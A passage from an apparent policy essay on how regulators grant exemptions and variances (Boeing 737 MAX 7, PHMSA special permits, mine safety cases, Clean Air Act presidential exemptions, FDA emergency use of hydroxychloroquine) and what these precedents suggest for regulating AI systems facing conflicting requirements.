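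A petitioner who wants to use an FAA exemption outside the United States must say so and explain why, and the FAA then checks the exemption against international standards. Even if the FAA approves, another country may refuse to let the aircraft operate there. AI systems often serve users in many countries at once, so a developer exempted by one regulator could still be in breach of another country's rules.

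### Boeing and the 737 MAX 7

The engines of Boeing's 737 MAX have a system that heats the inlet, at the front of the engine housing, to keep ice from forming. In August 2023 the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition in an existing type of aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023) warned that using the system in dry air for more than five minutes could overheat the inlet in certain conditions, and told pilots to limit their use of the system. Aircraft already in service could keep flying under that instruction, but Boeing also wanted to deliver a smaller model, the MAX 7, which the FAA had not yet certified.

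Boeing had no permanent fix ready. According to AP's *Boeing still hasn't fixed this problem on Max jets*, it needed an exemption to begin deliveries. It petitioned for one in late 2023. The FAA's notice of the petition, issued on 28 November, listed seven airworthiness provisions on the inlet's structure and the anti-ice system. Boeing asked for partial relief from them until 31 May 2026, while it developed and certified a design that would not overheat.

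Boeing publicly defended its request by saying that MAX 7 pilots would follow the same anti-ice instructions as pilots of other MAX aircraft, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Boeing seeking federal safety exemption for its 737 Max airliner*. That would make the new model about as safe as existing ones in this respect. But Part 11 requires comparing the exemption with the rule, and an aircraft that met the rule would not depend on pilots remembering a time limit. Boeing did have a practical point, since keeping the MAX 7 out of service would not remove the hazard from aircraft already flying. The FAA had also said in 2023 that it knew of no case of the overheating in service.

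Senator Tammy Duckworth (2024) wrote to the head of the FAA on 24 January 2024 to oppose the exemption. She warned that the engine housing could break apart and fall off, and that debris could pierce the cabin and endanger passengers in window seats behind the wing, or cause the pilots to lose control. In 2018, a loose piece of engine housing had smashed a window on an older 737 flown by Southwest Airlines and killed the passenger beside it, although the cause in that case was a broken fan blade.

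Boeing withdrew the petition at the end of January 2024 and said it would fix the design during certification instead. The public docket had made opposition easier, because anyone could find out which rules Boeing wanted to be exempt from, why and for how long, while there was still time to object. But the docket was not the only factor. On 5 January a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, which made any request by Boeing for leniency much harder to defend. The usual 20-day comment period would also have ended in December, so the senator's letter probably mattered more as political pressure than as a formal comment.

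The withdrawal also meant that the FAA never had to decide whether instructions to pilots could replace a safer design, so other manufacturers did not learn how it would rule. An AI developer could similarly withdraw a petition it expected to lose. The regulator might still publish its staff's analysis, so that later petitioners would not have to start again.

### How often agencies grant requests

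Nielson's survey, published in 2018, is a rare attempt to compare how agencies handle such requests. He sent many agencies a five-part questionnaire asking what authority they had to excuse parties from rules, how often they used it and what procedures they followed. Nine replied, though not to every question. He then interviewed officials at four of them: the FAA, the mine safety agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Treasury bureau that regulates alcohol and tobacco. The interviews were not recorded, but interns took notes, and the four agencies checked a draft for accuracy.

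The table gives the main counts that the agencies reported.

| Agency and type of request | Requests | Share granted |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, exemptions outside drones | 400–500 a year | About 75% |
| FAA, drones | More than 16,000 since August 2016 | About 25%, with slightly under 50% denied and the rest undecided |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, exemptions | About 16,000 a year | 70–85%, depending on type |
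| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, exemptions | About 1,100 a year | Just under 60% |
| Mine Safety and Health Administration, petitions for modification | About 50 a year | About 36% |
| Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau, waivers | Fewer than 25 a year | About 85% |
| Employee Benefits Security Administration, exemptions | Usually fewer than 100 a year | Not many, and none in the first seven months of 2017 |

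These numbers are a poor guide to how strict each agency is. The mine agency's 36% may make it look stricter than it is, because Nielson notes that many petitioners withdrew their requests before a decision. The hazardous-materials agency pointed him to the handbook of its "approvals" programme, so many of its 16,000 requests may have been for routine permissions rather than relief from a rule the petitioner could not meet. The nine agencies chose to reply, so they are not a random sample of the government. The counts are also about nine years old, and they do not show whether the exemptions turned out to be safe.

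The mine agency publishes each petition and then sends investigators to the mine, who report the facts without recommending a decision. Senior officials make a proposed decision, which a party can appeal to an administrative law judge (a hearing officer within the executive branch) and then to the agency's assistant secretary. The process took about nine months on average. Apart from the miners' unions, few people commented. An AI regulator could also separate investigators from decision-makers. Its technical staff could confirm that a set of requirements cannot all be met together without choosing which one to relax.

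Publicity can discourage companies from applying. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a programme that exempted firms from the usual disclosure rules so that they could test new ways of disclosing information to customers, but no firm had used it. The bureau had issued only one letter under a second programme, which let staff say that they did not intend to recommend action against a new product. Officials were not sure why, but thought that firms might be unwilling to pay for the first application or to expose themselves to public scrutiny. AI developers guard details of their systems closely, so some might also prefer to breach a requirement quietly.

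Nielson concluded that the danger of abuse depends on the procedure. He worried most about an agency that acts without a request, under vague standards and without public comment, and less about one that receives a formal request, takes comments and applies neutral standards. The agencies that answered his question about outside influence said that outsiders generally took no part in these decisions.

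### ACUS's advice

Nielson carried out the study for ACUS, which used it to write Recommendation 2017-7. Agencies need flexibility when a rule fits badly, but excusing only some parties can be favouritism or look like it. The recommendation therefore advises agencies to treat similar parties alike unless there are extenuating circumstances, and to announce how long each exemption lasts.

ACUS also wants agencies to set standards and procedures for exemptions and make them public. It says agencies should consider taking public comments both before adopting the standards and before approving individual requests. They should also explain each decision in writing and publish the explanation where privacy and other legal or policy concerns allow. Much of this advice is less demanding than the FAA's practice, as it uses phrases such as "should consider" and "to the extent practicable". ACUS also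 says it does not intend to limit agencies' broad discretion over their resources.

Its firmest advice is that agencies should consider revising rules from which they regularly grant exemptions, and should try to write regulations that do not need routine exemptions. If the obstacle is a statute, Congress should consider changing it. Revision takes more resources than granting another exemption, but it lets the public comment on the new rule and helps parties that never knew they could ask for relief.

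The mine agency gave an example of where this might apply. Its rules did not ordinarily let miners blow dust off themselves with pressurised air. After an outside company built a machine that did this safely, the agency began readily approving petitions to use it. At some point, changing the rule to allow the machine becomes simpler than approving each petition. Similarly, if several developers showed that the same two requirements for AI systems contradict each other, the regulator should correct the specification after the first few exemptions.

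### Exemption by email

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act governs standards for hazardous air pollutants such as mercury. Paragraph (i)(4) lets the president exempt a polluter from one of these standards for up to two years if he determines that the technology to implement the standard "is not available" and that the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States. He must report each exemption to Congress. The provision dates from 1970, and no president had used it before 2025.

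In March 2025 EPA announced that companies could ask for these exemptions, and gave them until the end of the month. The ProPublica investigation *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) found that an email was enough. EPA set up an inbox and passed the requests to the White House. Hundreds of companies wrote in, according to Truthout (2026). EPA acknowledged that its air-quality experts played no meaningful role in choosing the facilities. ProPublica had to file public records requests to obtain about 3,000 pages of these emails. The FAA normally puts exemption requests in a public docket and invites comments.

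President Donald Trump granted most of the exemptions through seven proclamations in 2025, according to *A Free Pass to Polluters* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions. *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (Just Security, 2026), by an NRDC lawyer, lists the facilities. They include 71 coal-fired power plants, about a third of the industry, and 70 chemical plants, 20 of which were added in July 2026. The president also exempted one of the country's two operating copper smelters, every coke oven plant and every plant that processes taconite, a low-grade iron ore. Another 40 exempt facilities sterilise medical equipment and other goods with ethylene oxide, which can cause cancer, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *CleanAIRE N.C. v. Trump*.

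By October 2026 the total had reached 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in Political Wire's *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (2026). About 3.3 million people lived within three miles of at least one. EPA had estimated that the updated rule for chemical plants would cut the industry's toxic emissions by more than 6,200 tons, according to NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump*.

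The proclamations gave little explanation. The coke oven proclamation, quoted in Earthjustice's (2025) complaint for the challengers, stated that the technology "does not exist in a commercially viable form" that would allow compliance by the deadlines. This is at least a possible reading of the statute, since equipment that works at one plant may be unaffordable at another, or suppliers may be unable to deliver it to every plant in time. But that argument needs evidence about each plant, and the proclamations contained none.

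The challengers argue that the evidence often showed the required technology was available. NRDC says EPA's own data show that most of the exempted coal plants were already using it. Many of the rules for chemical plants and coke ovens require work practices, such as regular leak checks, rather than special technology. In October 2025 EPA concluded that coke plants would not face "significant immediate compliance challenges" in meeting their standards. Six weeks later the president determined that the technology to meet those standards was not available. The challengers also argue that the law allows exemptions only for individual facilities, based on findings specific to each, and not for whole industries at once.

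These are an opponent's arguments, and no court has tested them. The government's main answer is that courts should not review the exemptions at all. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in the chemical-plant case in May, argues that the Clean Air Act sets out in detail which decisions courts may review and does not include this one, and that Congress can oversee the exemptions through the president's reports. It also calls each exemption a "modest extension of time" that restricts nobody's rights. If a court did review an exemption, the government argues, it should ask only whether the president had made the required determination, not whether the technology was in fact available.

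On that view the statutory test hardly constrains the president, because nobody outside Congress can check whether a polluter met it. No petition is published either, so neighbours and independent engineers could not challenge a company's claims before the president accepted them. The test also does not require the president to find that people near an exempted plant will be as well protected as before, or even that the added risk is small.

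A legislature could easily write a similar override into an AI statute, since governments treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. The government might sometimes need to act quickly and secretly. But a developer facing contradictory requirements could then ask the president to excuse it from whichever one it liked least, without showing that they conflicted. The legislature could limit that risk by requiring separate findings for each system, setting a minimum level of safety, and requiring the request to be published once secrecy was no longer needed.

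By August 2026 NRDC and its partners had brought five lawsuits in the federal district court in Washington, and no judge had decided whether the exemptions were lawful. In March a judge combined four of the cases, which concern chemical plants, coke ovens, taconite plants and sterilisers, to settle common legal questions, including whether a court may review the exemptions.

The fifth case, over the coal plants, may never be decided. Judge Paul Friedman stayed it in September 2025 because EPA was reconsidering the underlying rule, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. The challengers objected that this would let the government avoid review indefinitely, but he refused to reconsider. In February 2026 the government told the court that EPA had taken final action on its proposal to repeal the 2024 standards, and the court stayed the case again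 in March. If the repeal survives, the coal plants will no longer need their exemptions, and the court may have no reason to decide whether the president could lawfully grant them.

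## Showing that the substitute is as safe as the rule

In an equivalence test, the regulator estimates how safe people would be under the rule and under the substitute, and grants the exemption if the substitute does at least as well. The result depends on which hazard the regulator measures, what it compares the substitute with, what evidence it accepts, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

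Suppose the shuttle's operator asks for an exemption from R2 so that the bus can brake at 3 m/s², and offers to fit better handholds. If the regulator counts only falls on board, the handholds must prevent as many injuries as gentle braking would. If it counts all injuries, the operator can also claim credit for stopping 12 metres sooner than a gently braking bus travelling at the same speed. Occasionally the hazard is absent, as when the American road-safety regulator exempted Nuro's delivery robot, which carries no people, from rules on windscreens and mirrors.

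The natural baseline is a version of the same product that complies with the rule. Boeing preferred to compare the MAX 7 with aircraft that already had the overheating problem, an easier standard to meet. When requirements are jointly infeasible, the natural baseline does not exist. In the shuttle example, no shuttle can meet R2 along with R1 and R3, so the regulator would have to compare the hard-braking shuttle with one that takes 6 seconds to stop, one that travels at 8 m/s, or the ordinary bus that passengers would otherwise catch. The hard-braking shuttle could easily be safer than one of these and more dangerous than another. The regulator should therefore choose the baseline before anyone sees the results.

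### How the hazardous-materials agency evaluates a permit

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates the transport of explosives, poisons and other dangerous goods. It calls its exemptions special permits, and a typical one lets a company use a container or method of transport that the rules do not allow.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 107* places the burden of proof on the applicant. The application must describe any relevant shipping and accident experience known to the applicant, identify any added risk, and explain how the applicant will address that risk. It must also support the claim of equal safety with analysis, data or test results. One accepted method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and trace the consequences.

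*Appendix A to Part 107* of the Code of Federal Regulations describes PHMSA's procedure. Staff first check that the application is complete, and they publish a summary of each new request and invite comments on it. Then they carry out two evaluations, sometimes at the same time.

In the technical evaluation, PHMSA's engineers and scientists judge whether the proposal would be at least as safe as the rule. Where appropriate, they consult the agencies responsible for aircraft, trucks, railways and ships, which can recommend extra precautions.

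The other evaluation assesses the applicant's fitness, meaning its demonstrated ability to comply with the rules and the permit. A computer searches the applicant's record over the previous four years for warning signs, such as an accident that killed or injured someone, or three or more accidents with bulk containers. If there are two or more of these signs, an official reviews the applicant more closely and can send inspectors to the site. If the inspectors find that the applicant has not properly corrected earlier violations, PHMSA must treat it as unfit and refuse the permit, however good the proposal is.

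Some rules set no level of safety for a substitute to equal. The applicant must then identify each hazard, each possible failure and its probability, and show how it will control the risk. PHMSA can grant the permit if it is consistent with the public interest and will "adequately" protect life and property. AI regulators may often need this fallback. For instance, a rule that forbids a system from copying itself to outside computers contains no accident rate that a substitute could match. "Adequately" gives the regulator much more discretion than "at least equal", so an AI regulator that relied on it would need to publish what it considers adequate.

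When PHMSA proposed to write the fitness check into its regulations, the American Trucking Associations objected that a large enough fleet would fail the automated search simply because it drives so many miles. It asked PHMSA to adjust for the size and use of each fleet. In *Hazardous Materials* (2015), PHMSA agreed that such adjustments would improve the reviews but said its databases could not yet support them. The warning signs in force in August 2026 were still simple counts of accidents. These counts can be a reason to look more closely at a company, but comparing companies requires an accident rate.

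### What the auditors found

For years PHMSA did not carry out much of this evaluation. *New Approaches Needed in Managing PHMSA's Special Permits and Approvals Program* (2010), an audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, sampled 122 applications for special permits from January 2004 to August 2008 and examined the 99 permits that remained after setting aside refusals and emergency permits. It reported that PHMSA had not considered the applicant's safety record for any of the 99. Officials told the auditors that a company's past accidents had no bearing on whether it could carry dangerous goods safely.

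For about 65% of the permits, PHMSA's safety evaluation was incomplete, lacked evidence of equal safety, or did not exist. The problem was far worse for renewals and for "party-to" permits, which let another company use an existing permit.

| Type of permit | Permits examined | Without an adequate safety evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Renewal | 38 | 37 | 97% |
| Party-to | 21 | 19 | 90% |
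| Total | 99 | 64 | 65% |

PHMSA usually evaluated a proposal the first time, then kept applying the result to later years and other companies, often without the original analysis on file. Officials said they had lost some of the records when they moved to a new computer system.

A missing analysis does not prove that a permit was dangerous, and the auditors did not compare the accident rates of permit holders with those of other companies. PHMSA maintained that permit holders had the better compliance record. The auditors found one company that received a permit after 321 incidents, and a renewal after 26 more, but they did not report how many shipments it had made.

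The explosives trucks are a more troubling case. Two permits allowed companies to carry explosives, oxidisers, flammable liquids and blasting caps on one vehicle, a combination that the ordinary rules prohibit. Between October 2005 and July 2008 these trucks had 14 serious incidents, 11 of them rollovers. After one rollover the tanks ruptured and their contents mixed, and the fire department evacuated everyone within a mile and a half. PHMSA's enforcement staff recommended changes in June 2007, but the agency did not tighten the permits until October 2009, after the Inspector General intervened.

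The Department of Transportation (2010) told Congress that the programme had suffered "almost a decade of neglect". PHMSA adopted written procedures and a new form for recording safety evaluations, and began checking applicants' records. Six months after the procedures took effect, the Inspector General testified that none of 20 permits PHMSA had issued since the start of 2010 had a fully supported safety determination (Scovel, 2010). All but one were renewals or party-to permits. In four cases the finding that the company was fit was also poorly supported, and PHMSA had renewed one permit although its own specialist judged the company unfit.

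Stronger reforms followed. A rule in PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials Transportation* (2011) required applicants to supply more information about their operations, accidents and risks. In 2012 Congress ordered the agency to put its procedures and criteria through notice and comment, which led to Appendix A in 2015. But PHMSA's *Special Permits Program Desk Guide* (2016) still lets staff renew a permit without a new technical evaluation if the one on file is "sufficient and complete". This is reasonable for a steel cylinder that has not changed, provided that staff read the earlier evaluation, but it would be a poor rule for an AI system, which may behave differently after each update.

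### One hazard or all of them

A substitute may protect people better against one danger and worse against another. In 1990 and 1991, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit decided several cases in which the main issue was whether the gain can make up for the loss. The United Mine Workers of America had brought the cases against the mine agency.

The 1990 case concerned the Emerald No. 1 coal mine. Conveyor belts are a common source of fire underground, so a safety standard prohibited mines from using air from the belt tunnel to ventilate the coal face, where miners work. Emerald used a canvas barrier to keep the belt air away from the face, but said the barrier made the ventilation worse. In 1982 it petitioned to remove the barrier and install carbon monoxide monitors, which detect a fire sooner than the usual heat sensors.

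The union replied that the standards gave miners a "double shield". The barrier kept smoke and flame away from them, and the sensors gave them time to escape. Emerald would improve the sensors but do without the barrier. The agency answered that mine safety standards work together, so the proper comparison was between the whole mine with the barrier and the whole mine with the monitors.

The agency had adopted a two-step test. The substitute must first serve the specific safety goal of the original standard, here protection from belt fires. The agency then adds up all the effects on safety, and the mine as a whole must be at least as safe as before. Williams (1990), in *International Union, United Mine Workers of America v. Federal Mine Safety*, upheld this test for the court. Under the union's approach, the agency would have to reject the monitors even if they clearly saved lives, and Williams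 thought Congress had not meant its standards to become "methodological fetishes". The court found the agency's reading of the statute reasonable but did not decide whether it was the best one. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a union could now ask a court to decide the question for itself.

The agency still had to do the comparison properly, and the court sent the decision back because of three gaps:

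- **Air speed.** The agency had removed all limits on the speed of the air, although its witnesses had studied the monitors only up to 300 feet per minute.
- **Smoke without carbon monoxide.** A slipping belt can produce dangerous smoke that the monitors miss. The agency said that heat sensors would miss it too. But the old arrangement was heat sensors plus a barrier, and the barrier would probably have stopped some of the smoke.
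- **False alarms.** The union had evidence that the monitors often gave false alarms, which could teach miners to ignore them. The agency had considered only whether the monitors would miss a fire.

A regulator could make all three mistakes with an AI system. It might rely on tests run in easier conditions than the system will face, forget one of the old precautions when setting the baseline, or ignore how people respond to a warning that is usually wrong.

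In April 1991 the union argued for the wider comparison. Jim Walter Resources wanted to run its cutting machines at 2,300 volts, which meant bringing high-voltage cables closer to the coal face than a standard allowed. The standard was meant to prevent explosions and electrical accidents. The union objected that more powerful machines would let the company cut longer and deeper panels of coal, which would expose miners to more dust and methane and make it harder for them to escape.

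The agency capped the size of the panels and granted the petition. It reasoned that the new cables were as safe as the old ones, that other standards already covered dust, ventilation and escape routes, and that there was no credible evidence that the company would violate those standards. Thomas (1991) applied the two-step test in *International Union, United Mine Workers of America v. Federal Mine Safety* and ruled for the agency.

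The union lost partly because its witnesses had not supported their fears with qualified testimony. The company formally had the burden of proof, but once it had produced good evidence about the cables, the union needed its own evidence about the dust. An objector who raises a side effect may therefore have to pay for the study that shows it, which is hard for a passengers' group to do when the AI developer holds all the data.

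The court's description of the first step also changed. In 1990 the substitute had to serve the standard's goal with "roughly comparable" success. Judge Edwards's opinion in a 1991 case about the Martinka No. 1 mine required "no less than the same degree of success". Henderson (2016) used the stricter version in *Rosebud Mining Company v. Mine Safety and Health Administration*.

The difference matters a great deal when requirements contradict each other. If no good substitute exists for any of the shuttle's three requirements, each relaxation makes one hazard worse, and the strict first step would force the regulator to refuse every petition, including one for the safest of the three shuttles. An arbiter for conflicting AI requirements would do better to compare the total harm under each relaxation and set a maximum for each hazard, so that no single group bears all the added risk.

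### How much experience is enough

Often the most persuasive evidence would be a long record without accidents. How long it must be follows from a short calculation. Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per unit of exposure, such as a mile or a year. The probability of seeing none in T units is e^(−λT). A regulator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ needs a record that would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate were λ or higher. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the record has to cover about

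T = 3/λ

units without an accident. In the Rosebud case, coal companies wanted to use electronic surveying instruments in places where a spark might ignite methane. An administrative judge noted that Rosebud had used them throughout its mines for more than 20 years without a citation. Twenty years without an ignition at one mine would only rule out a rate higher than about one in seven years.

Recent federal estimates put the death rate on American roads at about 1.1 per 100 million vehicle miles. To show that it is safer than that, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 3/(1.1 × 10⁻⁸), or about 270 million, miles without a death. One death raises the required distance to about 430 million miles, and two raise it to about 570 million. Deaths caused by other drivers must also count, because the national rate includes them.

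With a shorter record, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average vehicle would have about a 74% chance of driving 27 million miles without a death. That record would not be enough for the developer to prove that the fleet was safer than average, or for an opponent to prove that it was more dangerous.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has one of the longest records. According to the company's analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough that chance matters little over that distance. Even if comparable drivers would have had only 100 injury crashes and the fleet had 18, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would be about 72% to 89%.

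The comparison could be biased, since Waymo chose the method and the crash rate for comparable human drivers on similar streets is an estimate. But that estimate would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate the difference. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer as measured by injury crashes overall.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The distance driven is just enough to show a death rate below the national average, and only if nobody died. The national average is a doubtful baseline for city taxis, because it includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal. If the death rate on Waymo's streets were normally half the national average, the company would need about 550 million miles without a death. To show that deaths had fallen by 82%, as injury crashes did, it would need about 1.5 billion miles without a death. A large fall in injury crashes makes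 a fall in deaths likely, but a system could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones.

An overall figure also cannot show whether a substitute serves the purpose of one particular rule. If a company asked to be excused from a rule meant to protect people behind a reversing car, the first step of the mine agency's test would require data on reversing accidents, and there would be far fewer of those than accidents overall. When the software is updated, adding up miles from different versions assumes that they are about equally safe, and the latest version may have driven only a small part of the total.

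Showing that catastrophes are rare enough is harder still. Suppose an AI system may cause at most one catastrophe per million system-years, where a system-year is one copy running for a year. The formula then requires three million system-years without a catastrophe. A developer running 1,000 copies would need 3,000 years to accumulate them, and one running a million copies would need three. But copies of the same software share the same faults, so a situation none of them has met, such as a new kind of cyberattack, could make them all fail together. Three years with a million copies might therefore reveal little more about that danger than three years with one.

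The evidence for such limits has to come mainly from analysis, as when PHMSA requires the probability of each failure. In the Rosebud case an engineer estimated a one in 10,000 chance that the methane detector would fail and the instrument would ignite at the same time. Such estimates can be very low because they combine two unlikely failures, but they are reliable only if a single cause, such as a crew that neglects its equipment, could not easily produce both.

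A mathematical proof is a stronger kind of analysis, but by Dalrymple and colleagues' formula its guarantee weakens with every step at which the world model might be wrong. A system that takes one step a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year, so to guarantee a yearly risk below one in a million, the chance of error per step, ε, could be no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Confirming that figure only by watching the model's predictions succeed would take 3/ε steps, which is again about three million years.

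The proof is still useful because engineers can test much of a world model without running the dangerous system. Physicists, for example, have already tested the laws of motion far more thoroughly than anyone could test a new shuttle. Many errors in the model would also be harmless, such as assuming that the brakes are weaker than they are. A petitioner relying on a proof would have to show that the remaining errors were harmless or rare enough to fit within the limit.

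## Conditions, time limits and withdrawal

Regulators often have to decide on an exemption before good evidence exists. They can attach conditions that limit the harm if the decision is wrong and help them discover the mistake.

Conditions also replace the old rule with a new one. Suppose a regulator excuses the shuttle from R2, provided that it never brakes harder than 3 m/s², exceeds 2 m/s² only after a fault, and has better handholds. The operator must still follow a braking rule, and the regulator can punish a breach. The eCFR's *Special permits* (49 CFR 190.341) similarly lets PHMSA, which regulates American pipelines as well as dangerous cargo, waive a pipeline safety rule by an order that sets conditions. PHMSA inspects for compliance with those conditions and takes enforcement action against violators.

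If the requirements are formal, the regulator should check the new rule together with the remaining ones, because a badly chosen condition can restore the conflict. For example, a compromise braking limit of 2.5 m/s² would break R1, because the shuttle would need 4.8 seconds to stop from 12 m/s.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, medical devices and products that emit radiation. It sets conditions on products that it has not approved, that cannot meet its standards, or that patients may need before the evidence is complete.

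### Medical devices under test

Before selling a high-risk medical device in the United States, a manufacturer must show the FDA that the device is safe and effective, which usually requires testing it on patients. An investigational device exemption, under 21 CFR Part 812, lets the manufacturer supply the unapproved device for a clinical study.

An institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects, must approve the study, and each patient must normally give informed consent. If the device poses a significant risk, the manufacturer must also apply to the FDA. The study may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. For less risky devices, the board's approval is enough.

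A doctor in the study who learns of a serious, unanticipated harm from the device must report it to the manufacturer and the board within 10 working days. The manufacturer must investigate immediately. If it finds an unreasonable risk to patients, it must stop every part of the study that presents the risk, without waiting for an order from the FDA. It must do so within five working days of that finding and within 15 working days of first hearing about the harm.

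The manufacturer may not promote the device, charge more than it needs to recover its costs, or prolong the study unduly. These limits remove much of the incentive to keep relying on the exemption instead of seeking approval.

Part 812 also covers changes to the product during the study. A significant design change needs the FDA's prior approval, while a small improvement prompted by the study's findings needs only a notice within five working days. An AI regulator could copy this rule but would find it harder to tell which changes are small, since a little extra training can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not expect.

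Consent would be even harder to copy. A patient can refuse an experimental heart valve, but someone driving behind an experimental shuttle has no such choice, so the regulator would have to protect that driver through the other conditions.

### Laser light shows

The FDA sets performance standards for electronic products that emit radiation, including lasers. Its laser standard limits visible beams from entertainment lasers to 5 milliwatts, about the power of a laser pointer. Such a beam is far too dim for an arena, so companies that put on large shows need a variance under 21 CFR 1010.4.

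The FDA can grant a variance if the product protects people from radiation at least as well as the standard would. It can also grant one if the product could not do its job while meeting the standard, or if a requirement is not appropriate for the product, but in both cases there must be "suitable means" of protection. Light shows fit the second of these three conditions best.

The usual conditions keep strong beams at least 3 metres above any surface where the audience can stand, and 2.5 metres to the side. A trained operator must control the show and stop it if anything becomes unsafe. The variance protects eyes by limiting where people point the laser, rather than limiting the laser itself as the standard does. This makes compliance harder to check, because an inspector can measure a laser's power at the factory but has to visit the show to see where the beams go.

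The regulation also allows the FDA to grant a variance only if the request is too narrow to justify amending the standard, or if there is not enough time to amend it. The FDA has nevertheless granted variances for light shows for decades. The differences between shows partly justify this, but the main conditions have become so uniform that they resemble a rule.

### Emergency use and the case of hydroxychloroquine

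In an emergency the FDA can authorise an unapproved medical product, or a new use of an approved one. The health secretary must first declare that the circumstances justify it. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), the agency must then find that:

- the emergency involves a serious or life-threatening disease;
- it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective";
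- its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved alternative is available.

The "may be effective" standard requires less evidence than ordinary approval, and laboratory and animal experiments can count. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* explains that an emergency use authorisation has no fixed expiry date and generally lasts as long as the secretary's declaration, unless the FDA revokes it earlier. To keep authorisations from becoming permanent by neglect, a 2013 amendment recorded in the U.S. Code requires regular reviews of the product's progress towards full approval.

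On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that develops and buys emergency medicines, had requested the authorisation that same day.

The evidence was thin, as FDA (2020) later set out in the memorandum explaining the revocation. In laboratory experiments, the drugs had acted against the virus at concentrations that seemed achievable with safe doses. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement but did not specify the comparison group's treatment. A French survey of 20 patients found that virus levels fell over six days, but the patients were not randomly assigned to treatment. Some countries' guidelines already recommended the drugs, and doctors knew their side effects well from treating other diseases.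 The FDA had no good evidence that the drugs saved lives, but it reasoned that patients with less virus would probably do better.

Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely, which made them hard to obtain for patients with other diseases and for clinical trials. Refusing the authorisation would not have stopped that.

The FDA limited emergency use of the anti-malarial drugs to patients who weighed at least 50 kilograms and could not join a clinical trial. The drugs had to come from the national stockpile, and the FDA set requirements for prescriptions, labelling, records and reports of side effects, according to *FDA Authorizes Emergency Use of Anti-Malarial Drugs from Strategic National Stockpile*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. In its instructions to doctors, the FDA recommended monitoring the heart during treatment and asked them to report each patient's outcome online.

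By June, trials had undermined the case for the drugs. A randomised trial of 150 patients found no difference in how soon patients cleared the virus with or without hydroxychloroquine. On 5 June the investigators running RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that they were closing its hydroxychloroquine arm. Of 1,542 patients who received the drug, 25.7% had died, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 who received usual care. The drug may not have caused the difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.98 to 1.26, so it was unlikely to reduce the death rate by more than about 2%.

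FDA pharmacologists also re-examined the laboratory studies from March. They concluded that the comparison with safe doses had used the wrong measure of the drug in the body, and that the authorised doses would leave far too little in the lungs to stop the virus. A dose high enough to work would probably have been toxic. This flaw was already in the March evidence, and a slower review might have caught it.

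By 6 May the FDA had also found 109 cases of serious heart problems in people who took the drugs for COVID-19, and 25 of those people had died. Most had also taken another medicine that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The FDA could not calculate how common such problems were, because it did not know how many people had taken the drugs.

The reporting condition largely failed. The stockpile had sent about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine to state and local authorities, but doctors had reported outcomes for only 1,763 patients. Many courses may never have reached a patient, so the true reporting rate is unknown. About 32% of the reported patients had died, but this was little evidence about the drug because most of them had been severely or critically ill and there was no comparison group.

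The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days, again at BARDA's request. Patients already taking the stockpiled drugs could finish their treatment if their doctors thought it necessary. Hydroxychloroquine remained approved for other diseases and stayed on the market. The stockpiled chloroquine had no approved use, so shipping it was no longer legal.

President Trump had repeatedly promoted the drugs, and critics said the FDA had put politics ahead of science, as Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) reported. Rick Bright, whom the government had moved out of BARDA, objected that some doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. The FDA replied that it had tested the imported drugs, according to Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020).

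Withdrawal came ten days after the RECOVERY announcement, which is fast for a regulator. It was easier because BARDA had no profit to lose and asked for the revocation itself. A company whose main product depended on an exemption would probably have fought to keep it.

The authorisation's own conditions contributed little to that decision, because the decisive evidence came from a trial in another country. An AI regulator could avoid relying on such luck by making the comparison a condition of authorisation. It could allow hard braking on a randomly chosen half of the shuttles and require the others to travel at 8 m/s. After a few months, it would know much more about which requirement to relax.

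### Six jobs for conditions

Regulators attach many different conditions, but most do one of six jobs.

| Job | Example | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on numbers or places | A pipeline special permit covers only a named stretch of pipe | A small trial yields little evidence about rare accidents |
| Compensating safeguard | A permit to carry dangerous goods may require extra inspections, special training or a fixed route | Staff may neglect it |
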